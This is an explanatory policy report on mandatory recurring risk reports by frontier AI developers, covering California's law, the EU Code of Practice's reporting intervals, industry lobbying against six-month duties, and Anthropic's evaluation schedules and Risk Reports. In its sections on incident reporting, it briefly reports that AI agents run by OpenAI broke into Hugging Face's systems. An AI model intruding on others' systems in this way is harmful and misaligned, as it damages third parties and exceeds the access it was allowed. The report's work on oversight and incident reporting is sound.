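# Mandatory recurring reports by AI developers: do they serve safety or take staff from safety work?

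## What recurring reporting means and what is in dispute

Governments increasingly require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report on the risks of those models at fixed intervals. Supporters expect the reports to make the companies more careful and to give regulators information they can use. Some developers object that the reports take up time that staff would otherwise spend making the models safer (the "diversion claim").

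Most of these duties are recent. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI, the industry's term for the most capable models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws cover transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. In the European Union, developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Microsoft's German subsidiary made the diversion claim explicitly while the Code was being drafted, objecting that reports every six months "will divert AI safety engineering and research resources". The objection appears in *Key opportunities for improvement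 in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which the Bundestag Lobbyregister (2026), the German parliament's register of lobbying, lists among Microsoft's filings of February 2025.

### What triggers a report, and who reads it

A periodic report is due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed. A change-triggered report is due when a model, its use or its risk changes materially, and an incident report is due within a set time after a harmful or dangerous event. A law can require all three. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, California's law requires large frontier developers to file a confidential risk summary every three months and to report major changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if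 someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

Incident reports arrive only after an event, and only if the event crosses a legal threshold. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recounts that California officials considered the break-in to fall below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Change-triggered reports have a different weakness, because the developer usually decides which changes are material, and a series of small changes may never qualify.

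Periodic reports avoid both problems but are repetitive, because the company must write one even when little has happened. If a periodic report fails to arrive, the regulator also knows that something is missing, whereas a regulator who receives no incident report cannot tell whether the quarter was safe or nobody disclosed an accident. The reporting interval, the time between two periodic reports, determines how old the regulator's latest information can get.

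Some reports go to the public and others to a regulator in confidence. A public report can be scrutinized by many critics, including academics, journalists and rival developers, but companies leave things out because some readers may want to copy or attack the model. A confidential report can contain more, but its value depends on a few officials having the skill to understand it and the means to keep it secret. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote that the EU had not yet demonstrated that it could protect such material from theft, and that a store of companies' forecasts about future models might help thieves decide whom to hack.

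### Assessing, documenting and publishing

People often conflate three jobs when they argue about reporting. Staff assess a risk by testing a model and judging what the results mean. In red-teaming, for instance, testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Staff then document the assessment by recording the methods, results and conclusions for readers who were not there. Finally, the company decides what to withhold and publishes the rest. A confidential filing requires assessment, documentation and a secure way to send the document, but not publication. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers the contents of its risk reports, publication and redactions, and review by outsiders in separate sections of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

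The distinction matters for any estimate of the staff time a report takes. If a company would have tested its model anyway, the hours its engineers spent testing should not be counted. Likewise, someone who credits a published report with a benefit, such as the discovery of a flaw, needs to show that the company would not have run the test, or would not have acted on the result, without the duty to publish.

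### How a report could serve safety

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made an early and detailed case for reporting in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. The group included researchers at Google DeepMind, so the idea came partly from inside the industry. They wanted reporting to raise awareness of large-scale risks, give developers a reason to adopt better safety practices, and let policymakers see enough of the technology to regulate it well. They proposed that developers share details of how they train and deploy their models only with government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts, and to other developers that contributed information of their own.

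A report can improve safety most directly by prompting an assessment that a developer in a hurry might skip. Kolt and colleagues suggest that mandatory reporting of test results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety, but they acknowledge that it may also discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Which effect is larger probably depends on how the rule is worded. A company can keep its report short by not testing if it must report only the results it has, but not if it must carry out a specified assessment and report the outcome.

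Outside readers may also find errors. Under the proposal by Kolt and colleagues, officials who doubted a report could question the developer, consult specialists or commission further tests. These officials would need technical competence, good information security, independence and the authority to act, a combination that Kolt and colleagues treat as something governments still have to build. Readers also cannot easily spot a result that the company left out. For this reason, GovAI, a research organisation on AI governance, took a mixed view of Anthropic's voluntary risk reports. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls them valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

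A series of reports can show change, which a single report cannot. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, grades AI companies' safety practices in successive editions of an index. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company's rank can change because its rivals' practices did, and outside graders made the comparison rather than the companies. Still, readers could make similar comparisons using developers' own reports if each edition covered the same questions.

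For policymakers, reports are valuable as evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that officials who respond to AI too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed. It presents California's law as a way to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks while legislators decide what to do next. The paper was written before the law's first year in force was over, and it describes the law's design but does not measure its results. The gap in information is real, however. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty under US law to disclose it if there is no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors. In October 2026 the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies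 also disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Finally, a mandatory report puts a company on record about its safeguards, so a regulator can penalise it for lying where it might otherwise have said nothing. In California, the penalty for a materially false statement about compliance is up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so the fine alone may not deter much. Kolt and colleagues expect sanctions to work partly by giving companies that could be punished for negligent reporting a reason to set up a process for getting their reports right.

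None of this settles how often a company should report. Kolt and colleagues argue for reporting in general but leave its timing and frequency open. They ask, for example, whether disclosure should come a set number of days before or after a model is deployed, or depend on the model reaching some level of capability or risk. A report at each release could serve most of the purposes above. The main difficulty is a developer's internal use of its own models, including unreleased ones. Such use can go on for months without a release, and a report tied to releases would miss it.

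### The diversion claim in four parts

Supporters of reporting do not deny that it costs something. Kolt and colleagues themselves list a lack of resources to collect, document and report the information among the obstacles to their proposal. The diversion claim goes further, and it combines four propositions that can be tested separately:

- The same people do the safety work and write the reports.
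- The number of such people cannot quickly grow.
- The report adds nothing to work that the company has already done.
- The displaced work would have reduced risk more than the report does.

The claim that recurring reports take staff from safety work is strongest if safety staff write the reports, the company cannot hire more people, the reports add nothing, and the hours would otherwise have gone to useful safety work. If a separate compliance team writes the reports, little safety work stops. If the company can hire, the loss is temporary. A report that does add something may be worth the hours, depending on what they would otherwise have achieved.

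Time records would be the best evidence on whether the same people do both the safety work and the reporting. They would need to include the hours researchers spend answering a report writer's questions and checking drafts, since even a dedicated writer depends on whoever ran the tests. Brundage estimated that a company already taking reasonable steps against major risks would need at most one more program manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to comply with the draft Code's provisions on the riskiest models, leaving aside one staffing target that he wanted to scrap. But this was an informed guess about a draft, and it covered far more than periodic reports. Brundage also shared some of the companies' worry, saying that an employee who documents safety should perhaps be working on safety itself.

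A shortage of qualified staff would show up as vacancies that stay open despite high pay, or as safety teams that stop growing while their budgets rise. Microsoft, in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, wrote of "finite risk management resources" and argued that few outside experts can assess the risks of these models. The phrase proves little, since all resources are finite. The scarcity of experts is the more serious point, because even a company with billions in revenue may be unable to hire enough of them. If companies filled the new posts quickly or moved the writing to someone else, that would be evidence against the proposition. Brundage suggested moving it to outside assessors, who could join a company for a week every few months and write up its compliance, becoming faster with practice.

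Software might also make reporting less dependent on the number of people available to write reports. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that manual compliance work will not keep up with AI systems as they grow and change, and that developers will have to automate it. The paper cites an estimate that compliance with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, before the Act became law, and covers the whole Act, so the cost of a periodic report can't be determined from it. Even if automation works for reports, someone who understands the tests would still have to check the text.

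One can check whether a report adds anything by comparing its required contents with what companies already produce. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* does this for the third draft of the Code, setting each proposed safety measure beside passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies. The two certainly overlap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025. But a policy states what a company intends to do, and a report on a particular model or period can reveal whether the company did it. Practice also varies, so a duty that adds nothing at one company may add a good deal at another. California's legislature found that not all developers were providing reporting that was "consistent and sufficient",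 in a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance rules and cases.

This part of the claim partly conflicts with the complaint about staff time, because a report that only repeats what a company has already written should not take long to produce. Repetition takes more time when regulators want the same facts in a different form. Brundage was concerned that the draft Code might require this by making companies rewrite, in slightly different words, their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Useful evidence would include the hours spent on a second report compared with the first, the share of text carried over, and any case in which a report led a company or regulator to act differently.

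The value of the displaced work is the hardest part to establish, because it requires knowing what staff would otherwise have done. Project records could support the claim that reporting takes staff from safety work if they showed that a report deadline had delayed a test or a security fix. They would count against it if they showed that the staff would otherwise have worked on products. Google's German subsidiary objected that six-monthly reports keep essential staff "away from core business" in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a filing that the Bundestag Lobbyregister (2025) dates to February 2025. Losing that time hurts the company, but it hurts safety only to the extent that the core business is safety work. Even if a delay were demonstrated, the risk that the delayed work would have removed would still have to be compared with the risk that the report helped someone notice.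 Brundage raises another possible harm, which timesheets would not record: badly aimed paperwork could give safety a bad name inside companies and distract employees and governments from more pressing problems.

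## The EU Code of Practice and the six-month reports companies opposed

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks arising from what those models can do. The Act presumes that a model carries such risks if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice sets out a detailed way to meet them.

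Signing the Code is voluntary. Independent experts wrote it, and EU authorities accept it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta does not appear on the Commission's list. Under the Act, signatories are expected to report regularly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act does not set how often, so the Code's drafters had to choose the intervals.

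### The second draft and the companies' objections

The drafters published a second draft on December 19, 2024 and a third on March 11, 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The second draft would have required companies to re-run their model evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, every six months. Companies would also have had to assess every six months whether they were following their own safety frameworks (adherence) and whether those frameworks were good enough (adequacy). The chairs who led the drafting called the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* a work in progress and expected significant changes before the next version.

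Companies lobbied German ministries to secure those changes. According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister, Google's German subsidiary filed *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper endorsed by several unnamed developers, and sent it to the federal ministry for digital affairs and transport on February 25, 2025. The subsidiary also filed *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which contains the complaint about "essential personnel away from core business", and sent it to the finance ministry on February 17. The register also shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which contains the warning about diverted safety engineers, to the economy ministry on February 10. Companies can file papers they did not write, and the register does not show who drafted any of these.

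The companies objected to different work in each paper. The joint paper concerns the work of assessing risk. In it, the companies wanted evaluations "tied to material changes rather than arbitrary timelines", which they said would prevent "the diversion of internal safety resources from more impactful measures". Microsoft's filing is mainly about writing up the assessment. Microsoft predicted that six-monthly reports on adherence and adequacy would produce "redundant documentation", and proposed that companies update their model reports only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. In its summary, Google objected to reports that companies must both draft and release, so its objection also covers publication.

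The claim that reporting takes staff from safety work is stronger for redundant documents than for repeated evaluations. Repeating an old evaluation may be a poor use of an engineer's week, but it is still safety work, so the dispute there is about which safety work should come first.

The papers also describe the second draft differently. Google's summary refers to reports due every six months, but the joint paper cites a provision that required a model report only when a company put a model on the market. If the joint paper's reading is right, the six-month duties covered evaluations and framework assessments, and the draft did not yet require recurring reports on each model.

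### The final intervals

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the numbered performance indicators, one of which had set the six-month interval for adherence assessments. The chairs wrote that they had instead "sharpened the reporting Commitments". Companies would write a model report for each model they put on the market, assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate, and regularly notify the AI Office of how they were carrying out the Code, with the details left to accompanying documents. The chairs were supposed to finish the Code by May 2, 2025, but the Commission published the final version on July 10.

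The final text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires companies to assess each year whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it. They must record each failure to follow it, explain why it happened, and plan a remedy if it could recur. The joint paper had asked the drafters to remove adherence assessments or at least make them annual, and the final text grants the second request.

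The six-month interval survived in the model report. The main deadlines are as follows.

| Duty | When it is due | Exemptions and allowances |
|---|---|---|
| First model report | By the time the company puts the model on the market | Up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay |
| Six-month update of the model report | At least every six months, if the model is among the company's most capable on the market | No update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report; if the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month; or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for each identified systemic risk |
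| Change-triggered update of the model report | Within a reasonable time after the company learns of grounds to believe that its case for the risks being acceptable no longer holds; before release, if the cause is a deliberate change that it will put on the market | The company may send the update up to 15 business days late, on the same conditions as a first report |
| Framework assessment | Every 12 months after the company puts the model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or its own adherence is materially undermined | No specific exemption |
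| Access to a new or updated framework | Within five business days of the company's internal approval | No specific exemption |
| Access to an updated model report | Within five business days of the company's internal approval | The 15-day allowance above |
| Initial incident report | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights | Later in exceptional circumstances |

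"Propensities" are a model's behavioural tendencies, and "affordances" include the tools and systems it can use. A company that relies on the "similarly safe or safer" exemption must justify the comparison with a safe reference model. The incident deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. After its first report, the company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could fall under the five-day limit if the AI Office counted it as a serious breach.

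A company owes the six-month update if anything about its model's capabilities, propensities or affordances has changed. A strictly periodic report would be due even if the model had not changed, while the change-triggered report that the companies wanted would be due only after a material change. Suppose a company releases its most capable model on January 10 and connects it to a few new tools in March, none of which it considers a material change. It still owes an update by July 10. The requirement therefore catches a series of small changes that a company could otherwise dismiss one at a time.

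Companies can still use the exemptions to avoid the report. If the company in this example plans to release a more capable model on August 1, it can skip the July update. A developer that replaces its leading model every few months may therefore rarely have to file one. The duty also covers only models on the market, not the internal use of unreleased ones. Model reports must describe how the model has been used in developing other models, but the AI Office learns little from this about a system that has no model report yet.

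An update can take considerable work. The company must go through the full process of identifying the model's systemic risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, although it can reuse any earlier part that is still appropriate. It must then justify its decision in writing, state the conditions under which the justification would fail, and give all the relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe, at a high level, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. In effect, the model report still requires the repeated evaluations from the second draft, but with exemptions.

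Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, welcomed the changes that had made the final Code simpler than the first drafts and closer to the wording of the Act. But it said on the day of publication that the testing duties were still broad and vague, and that the Code still involved too much bureaucracy.

### How well the papers support the diversion claim

None of the three papers says how many hours or staff a report would take, or gives an example of safety work it would delay. The companies could not have kept records of duties that had not begun. But several developers already tested their models and published the results, so they could have counted the hours spent on one such document and estimated how many more hours the draft would require.

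The claim that safety staff would do the work is plausible for evaluations, which require skills few others have, but less convincing for the adherence assessments. In the joint paper, the companies complained that these assessments "resemble compliance audits", and an audit team can check whether colleagues followed a procedure without knowing how to design a biological weapons test. Engineers would still have to answer the auditors' questions. Auditors also have a role under the final text, in which companies are to assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board or another independent body that risk management is adequate.

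The companies also argued that the six-month reports were redundant, because the model report already required extensive documentation of how a company applied its safety framework, and the AI Office could judge compliance from that. This is partly right, since a good model report would reveal many failures to follow the framework. But it concerns one model, and a company can also break its own rules in ways that no single model report would cover, for example by leaving a post responsible for risk unfilled. The overlap is a reason to let companies reuse text, and the final Code lets them refer to information they have already sent to the AI Office instead of writing it again. One report can also cover several models if the company's risk management for one makes no sense without reference to the others.

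The papers give the least detail about the value of the work that reporting would displace. The joint paper does not name the "more impactful measures" that repeated evaluations would crowd out. In its summary's passage on performance indicators, Google complains that companies would have to draft reports "instead of working on core safety and business", but does not say how much of the lost time would come from each.

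In its filing, Microsoft also opposed a provision in the second draft that would have had companies commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours to risk assessment. It argued that this could lock in current methods and discourage companies from developing better techniques and automated tools, for instance for red-teaming. The provision might have appealed to a company worried about staff being diverted from safety work, because a guaranteed share of hours would protect that work from other demands.

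This is a reasonable objection. If a company automated half of its red-teaming, its engineers would spend fewer hours on risk assessment and the company could miss the target, even though its models were no less safe. A fixed percentage also rewards slow work. But the same reasoning weakens the case against repeated evaluations. If companies can automate much of their testing, running the tests again after six months should take less work each time. Staff would still need to put substantial work into interpreting the results and deciding what to do about them, but a safety team would least want to skip those parts.

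The companies also had concerns besides staff time. Elsewhere in the joint paper, they proposed replacing a description of all tests and test results with "a general statement explaining any testing carried out on the model", because the results could contain trade secrets. This would save some writing, but its main effect would be to withhold the results. The concern may be legitimate, but it needs a different remedy, such as confidentiality, and it is not evidence that reporting takes staff from safety work.

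Together, the papers show that companies expected the second draft to be burdensome, and they identify some real duplication, but they do not establish that the burden would have reduced safety. The final text also requires less than the papers described. A company with a single leading model would normally owe at most two six-month updates and one framework assessment a year, plus any reports triggered by changes and any filings outside the EU.

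### Why the drafters kept a fixed interval

The chairs' published reasons concern regular reporting more than the choice of six months. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* they pointed out that the Act calls for regular reporting, partly so that the AI Office can monitor whether the Code is working. They wanted the AI Office to see trends in the development of the most advanced models and to improve its judgements as new information arrived. They also wanted rules that companies could clearly understand and not easily get around. A fixed date is clearer and harder to get around than a duty to report "material" changes.

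A recital in the final chapter says that after a serious incident, the information needed to explain it may be scattered across a company, lost or overwritten. This is another reason to document continuously, and a regular report may encourage a company to keep its documentation in order. But the recital does not show that the company needs to send the documents to the AI Office every six months, because it could keep them and hand them over on request, as the Code already requires for some technical details.

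In the final recitals, the drafters acknowledged that risk assessment and mitigation merit "significant investment of time and resources", and company boards must oversee whether the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer whose report-writing left its safety team short of resources might therefore be breaking another part of the Code. The third draft also invited companies to show that a less burdensome method achieved equal or better safety, in which case the drafters would support its wider use. The objections in the German register included no such demonstration.

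The text does not explain why the interval should be six months instead of four or nine. The requirement to describe development plans for the next six months fits the interval but does not justify it. Anthropic's experience of moving its own evaluations from every three months to every six is more useful evidence than anything in the drafts.

The regulator's staff time is also limited. In a statement accompanying the final chapter, the chairs wrote that the AI Office had exceptional employees but too few, and that they "constantly have to meet urgent deadlines". The chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. They had drafted the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each sent two updates a year for one model, a unit of that size could read all 30 carefully. But the chairs also cited estimates that hundreds of models would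 pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission narrows the definition, the reports could divert the regulator's experts, as well as the companies', from other work.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, argued in a report called *Coded for Privileged Access* that the companies had too much influence over these choices. The third draft confirms that the chairs and vice-chairs held workshops specifically for model providers. It also lists channels open to others, including a survey on the second draft that drew 336 submissions. The number of submissions is weak evidence of influence, because a survey, unlike a workshop, doesn't let participants answer a drafter's doubts on the spot.

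The changes between the second draft and the final text are consistent with this criticism. Companies asked for a yearly adherence assessment and more weight on actual changes, and the final Code has both, although it kept the six-month update. But the drafters may simply have found those particular arguments persuasive. Either way, the lack of figures is harder to excuse because companies that could speak directly to the drafters had a good opportunity to show them how much staff time a report takes. If they did so, the evidence does not appear in the papers they filed in Germany.

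### Testing whether a disclosure is necessary

The standard proposed in Google's summary is that transparency requirements be "proportionate, necessary and bound to an explicit objective in the AI Act". Much of this was already part of the drafters' approach. EU law has a general principle of proportionality, and the chairs set out their version in the third draft, under which a measure should be suitable and necessary for achieving its aim, and its burden should not be excessive compared with that aim. EU courts generally take "necessary" to mean that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well.

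Under Google's wording, a disclosure must also serve an objective stated in the Act, so a regulator cannot justify it by saying that the public would find it interesting or that it might be useful someday. For the most advanced models, the relevant objective is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

The final Code comes close to this standard for publication. Companies must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary of a model report if the model is about as safe as a reference model, or safer. If all their models meet that condition, they need not publish a summary of the framework either. The AI Office receives the full framework and model reports, except for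 any redactions to a model report that national security law requires.

A company might find in testing that its updated model has become better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in the software that hospitals use. Large-scale cyberattack is one of the systemic risks that every signatory of the Code must examine. The company already has the test results, but who else should see them?

Sending the full results to the AI Office is suitable because officials can use them to check the company's claim that the risk is acceptable. A short statement that the company tested the model and found the risk acceptable would be less burdensome, but it would not work as well because officials could not tell whether the tests were too easy. The burden of sending the full results is modest, since the company has already produced them and only has to spend some time explaining how it ran and scored the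 tests, so the disclosure passes the proportionality test.

Hospitals and security researchers could use a public warning that the model has improved at this kind of attack, and outside experts might notice a flaw in the company's method. Publishing a complete record of successful attacks would serve these purposes too, but it would also help attackers. A summary of the results and safeguards would give most readers what they need, so only the summary should be public. The company could still share the full record privately with the makers of the affected software, which would reduce the risk more than publishing it.

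The same test applies to the six-month interval. Companies proposed reporting after each material change instead. This is less burdensome, so the six-month update is necessary only if change-triggered reports would miss something important. They could miss a series of small changes, or a change the company didn't notice because no fixed date required it to check. These reasons mostly don't apply when the model is unchanged, so the final Code's exemption is sensible under this test. New testing methods can reveal dangers in an unchanged model, but a company that learns of a method materially better than its own may already be required to submit a change-triggered update.

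The test is weaker in practice than on paper because the company applies it first, and a developer with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that publication is unnecessary. It might argue that the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk by itself. That argument holds only if the AI Office has the staff to find what outside readers would find, so the chairs' worries about staffing count in favour of publication.

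### Enforcement since August 2026

Signatories had about a year to work with the AI Office before the Commission could enforce the rules. The Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls began on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

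By early October 2026, these powers were two months old, too new to show whether six-month updates make models safer. A model that went on sale the day enforcement began would not need one until February 2027, and might qualify for an exemption then. Any early fine or recall would also be weak evidence about the reporting interval, unless the problem was found through a six-month update.

Officials could learn more from information requests, including whether reporting takes staff from safety work. The Code requires signatories to keep track of their processes and main decisions in managing systemic risk, and to give the AI Office this information on request. Officials could ask who prepared the latest update of a model report, how long it took, and what it delayed or changed. The companies that objected in 2025 could then support their claim with records instead of predictions.

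## Anthropic's move from three-month to six-month evaluations

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, took effect in September 2023, before any law required testing at set intervals. It committed the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute" had risen fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in the efficiency of training methods, so doubling both raises it fourfold. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval to six months.

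By then Anthropic had used the three-month interval for a year, and it explained why it made the change. But the interval applied to evaluations, not reports, and Anthropic could revise the policy that set it.

### A year of testing every three months

The compute trigger covered growth in training, while the calendar trigger covered post-training enhancements, such as fine-tuning and better tools, which can make a model more capable without another large training run. Anthropic also intended that a model that passed its tests would need about six times its effective compute to reach a dangerous level. Since that margin was larger than the fourfold step between tests, a model should not have been able to reach that level between one round and the next.

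Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the three-month interval "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and improving methodologies". In a separate log of updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted it had finished its latest evaluations three days late. It said the delay had let its teams improve their elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) and that a six-month interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

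The same log lists other shortcomings. Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try a task several times and counting its best attempt, or asking it to reason step by step. In one domain, the staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin, and Anthropic conceded that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. This strengthens the case for the longer interval, because even frequent tests give little protection if their schedule depends on an unreliable margin. But asking a model to reason step by step takes little time, so haste probably does not explain every gap.

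Much could also change in three months. In 2024 Anthropic's teams informally estimated about a 30 percent chance that three more months of better elicitation, with no further large-scale training, would take their model past a warning level for autonomous replication. They gave the same figure for at least one warning level for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had set the warning levels below the point of real danger, and staff cautioned against treating the estimates as very precise. Still, if the company believed them, it had a reason to test again soon.

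Critics mostly attacked the wording of the new rule. Some objected that Anthropic had promised to check routinely whether six months had passed, which is weaker than promising to complete an evaluation at least every six months. An Anthropic employee replied that the two promises were equivalent. Others thought it reasonable to require only that a new round start after six months, because nobody knows in advance how long a thorough evaluation will take, but they noted that completed evaluations could then be more than six months apart. Critics also complained more broadly that the 2024 version replaced numerical thresholds with descriptions, which made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept its word.

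Anthropic's explanation supports part of the claim that recurring reports take staff from safety work. The same teams ran the tests and improved them, so more time on one meant less on the other. The displaced work was also safety work, and the companies that lobbied against the EU's six-month duties did not clearly show that this was true for their own staff. But Anthropic did not say how many staff hours were involved or name any improvement that had to wait, and it was explaining why it had relaxed a deadline it had just missed.

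Anthropic's explanation also concerns assessing risk, not writing reports about it. In the revision that lengthened the interval, Anthropic introduced two new kinds of internal document, Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports, because it expected decision-makers to judge risk better with all the evidence in one place. It would probably not have added these reports if paperwork had been the main burden on its safety teams.

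### Risk Reports under version 3

On February 24, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the recurring deadline applies to a public Risk Report, due every three to six months. Evaluations continue between these reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, gives results on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions).

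A system card accompanies a model's release, whereas a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models together, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models already covered. In it, the company has to

- give an overall judgement of the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk;
- disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from what the previous report described;
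- review decisions to use risky models internally that it took between reports;
- account for any missed goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of planned safety work.

The second and third items require a series of reports, because they compare what the company did with what it had said earlier. GovAI found that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. It also judged the contents broadly consistent with California and EU requirements, so a company could reuse much of one assessment for several readers.

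Anthropic combines periodic reports with reports triggered by changes in its models. It must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed. For a significantly riskier internal model, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model is riskier. These updates make a long interval between full reports safer, although Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

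Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, internal subject matter experts "conduct risk assessments and draft the Risk Report". So the first part of the diversion claim, that the same people do the safety work and write the reports, holds for Anthropic. Colleagues then comment on the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

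According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, emphasised how laborious it had been to put the existing protections in place under the earlier policy. People involved have also worried that complying with such a policy can pull safety-minded employees away from their top priorities. But staff found writing an earlier report on safeguards useful, because collecting information from across the company revealed where the protections were weakest. Having to update the report also helped, because colleagues who later wanted to loosen a safeguard knew they would have to explain the change the next time.

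Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automated AI research has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review.

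The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, and that its basic design principle was flexibility. His objection matters for the evaluation interval too, because a company can change a voluntary interval whenever its board agrees, so outsiders cannot plan around it as they could around a legal deadline.

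### The reports so far

The series grew out of a pilot report on misalignment risk. Anthropic (2025) completed the main draft on August 20, 2025, then revised it after reviews by an internal team and by METR, the evaluation nonprofit. On February 10, 2026, the company published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, because it found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research.

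Anthropic published the first Risk Report under version 3 later that month, at more than 100 pages. The next appeared on August 14 and ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The gap was just under six months, close to the longest Anthropic had allowed itself.

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, keeps the three-to-six-month range, but the information in a report may now be older. Version 3.0 required a report to cover every model that was public when the report was published. Anthropic may now choose a coverage date up to 30 days before publication, which it said would make it easier to be thorough without adding recent developments at short notice. The August report's coverage date was July 15, 30 days before publication, so the company did not have to include Claude Opus 5, which it released between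 those dates. If Anthropic waits six months for the next report and readers get no update on a model in the meantime, their latest full account of it can be about seven months old.

METR, which had access to some unpublished material, reviewed the section of the February report on the risk that models automate research. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from this source as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. This was a criticism of Anthropic's argument, not a finding that the models were dangerous. METR could make it only because Anthropic had written the argument down instead of just reporting test results.

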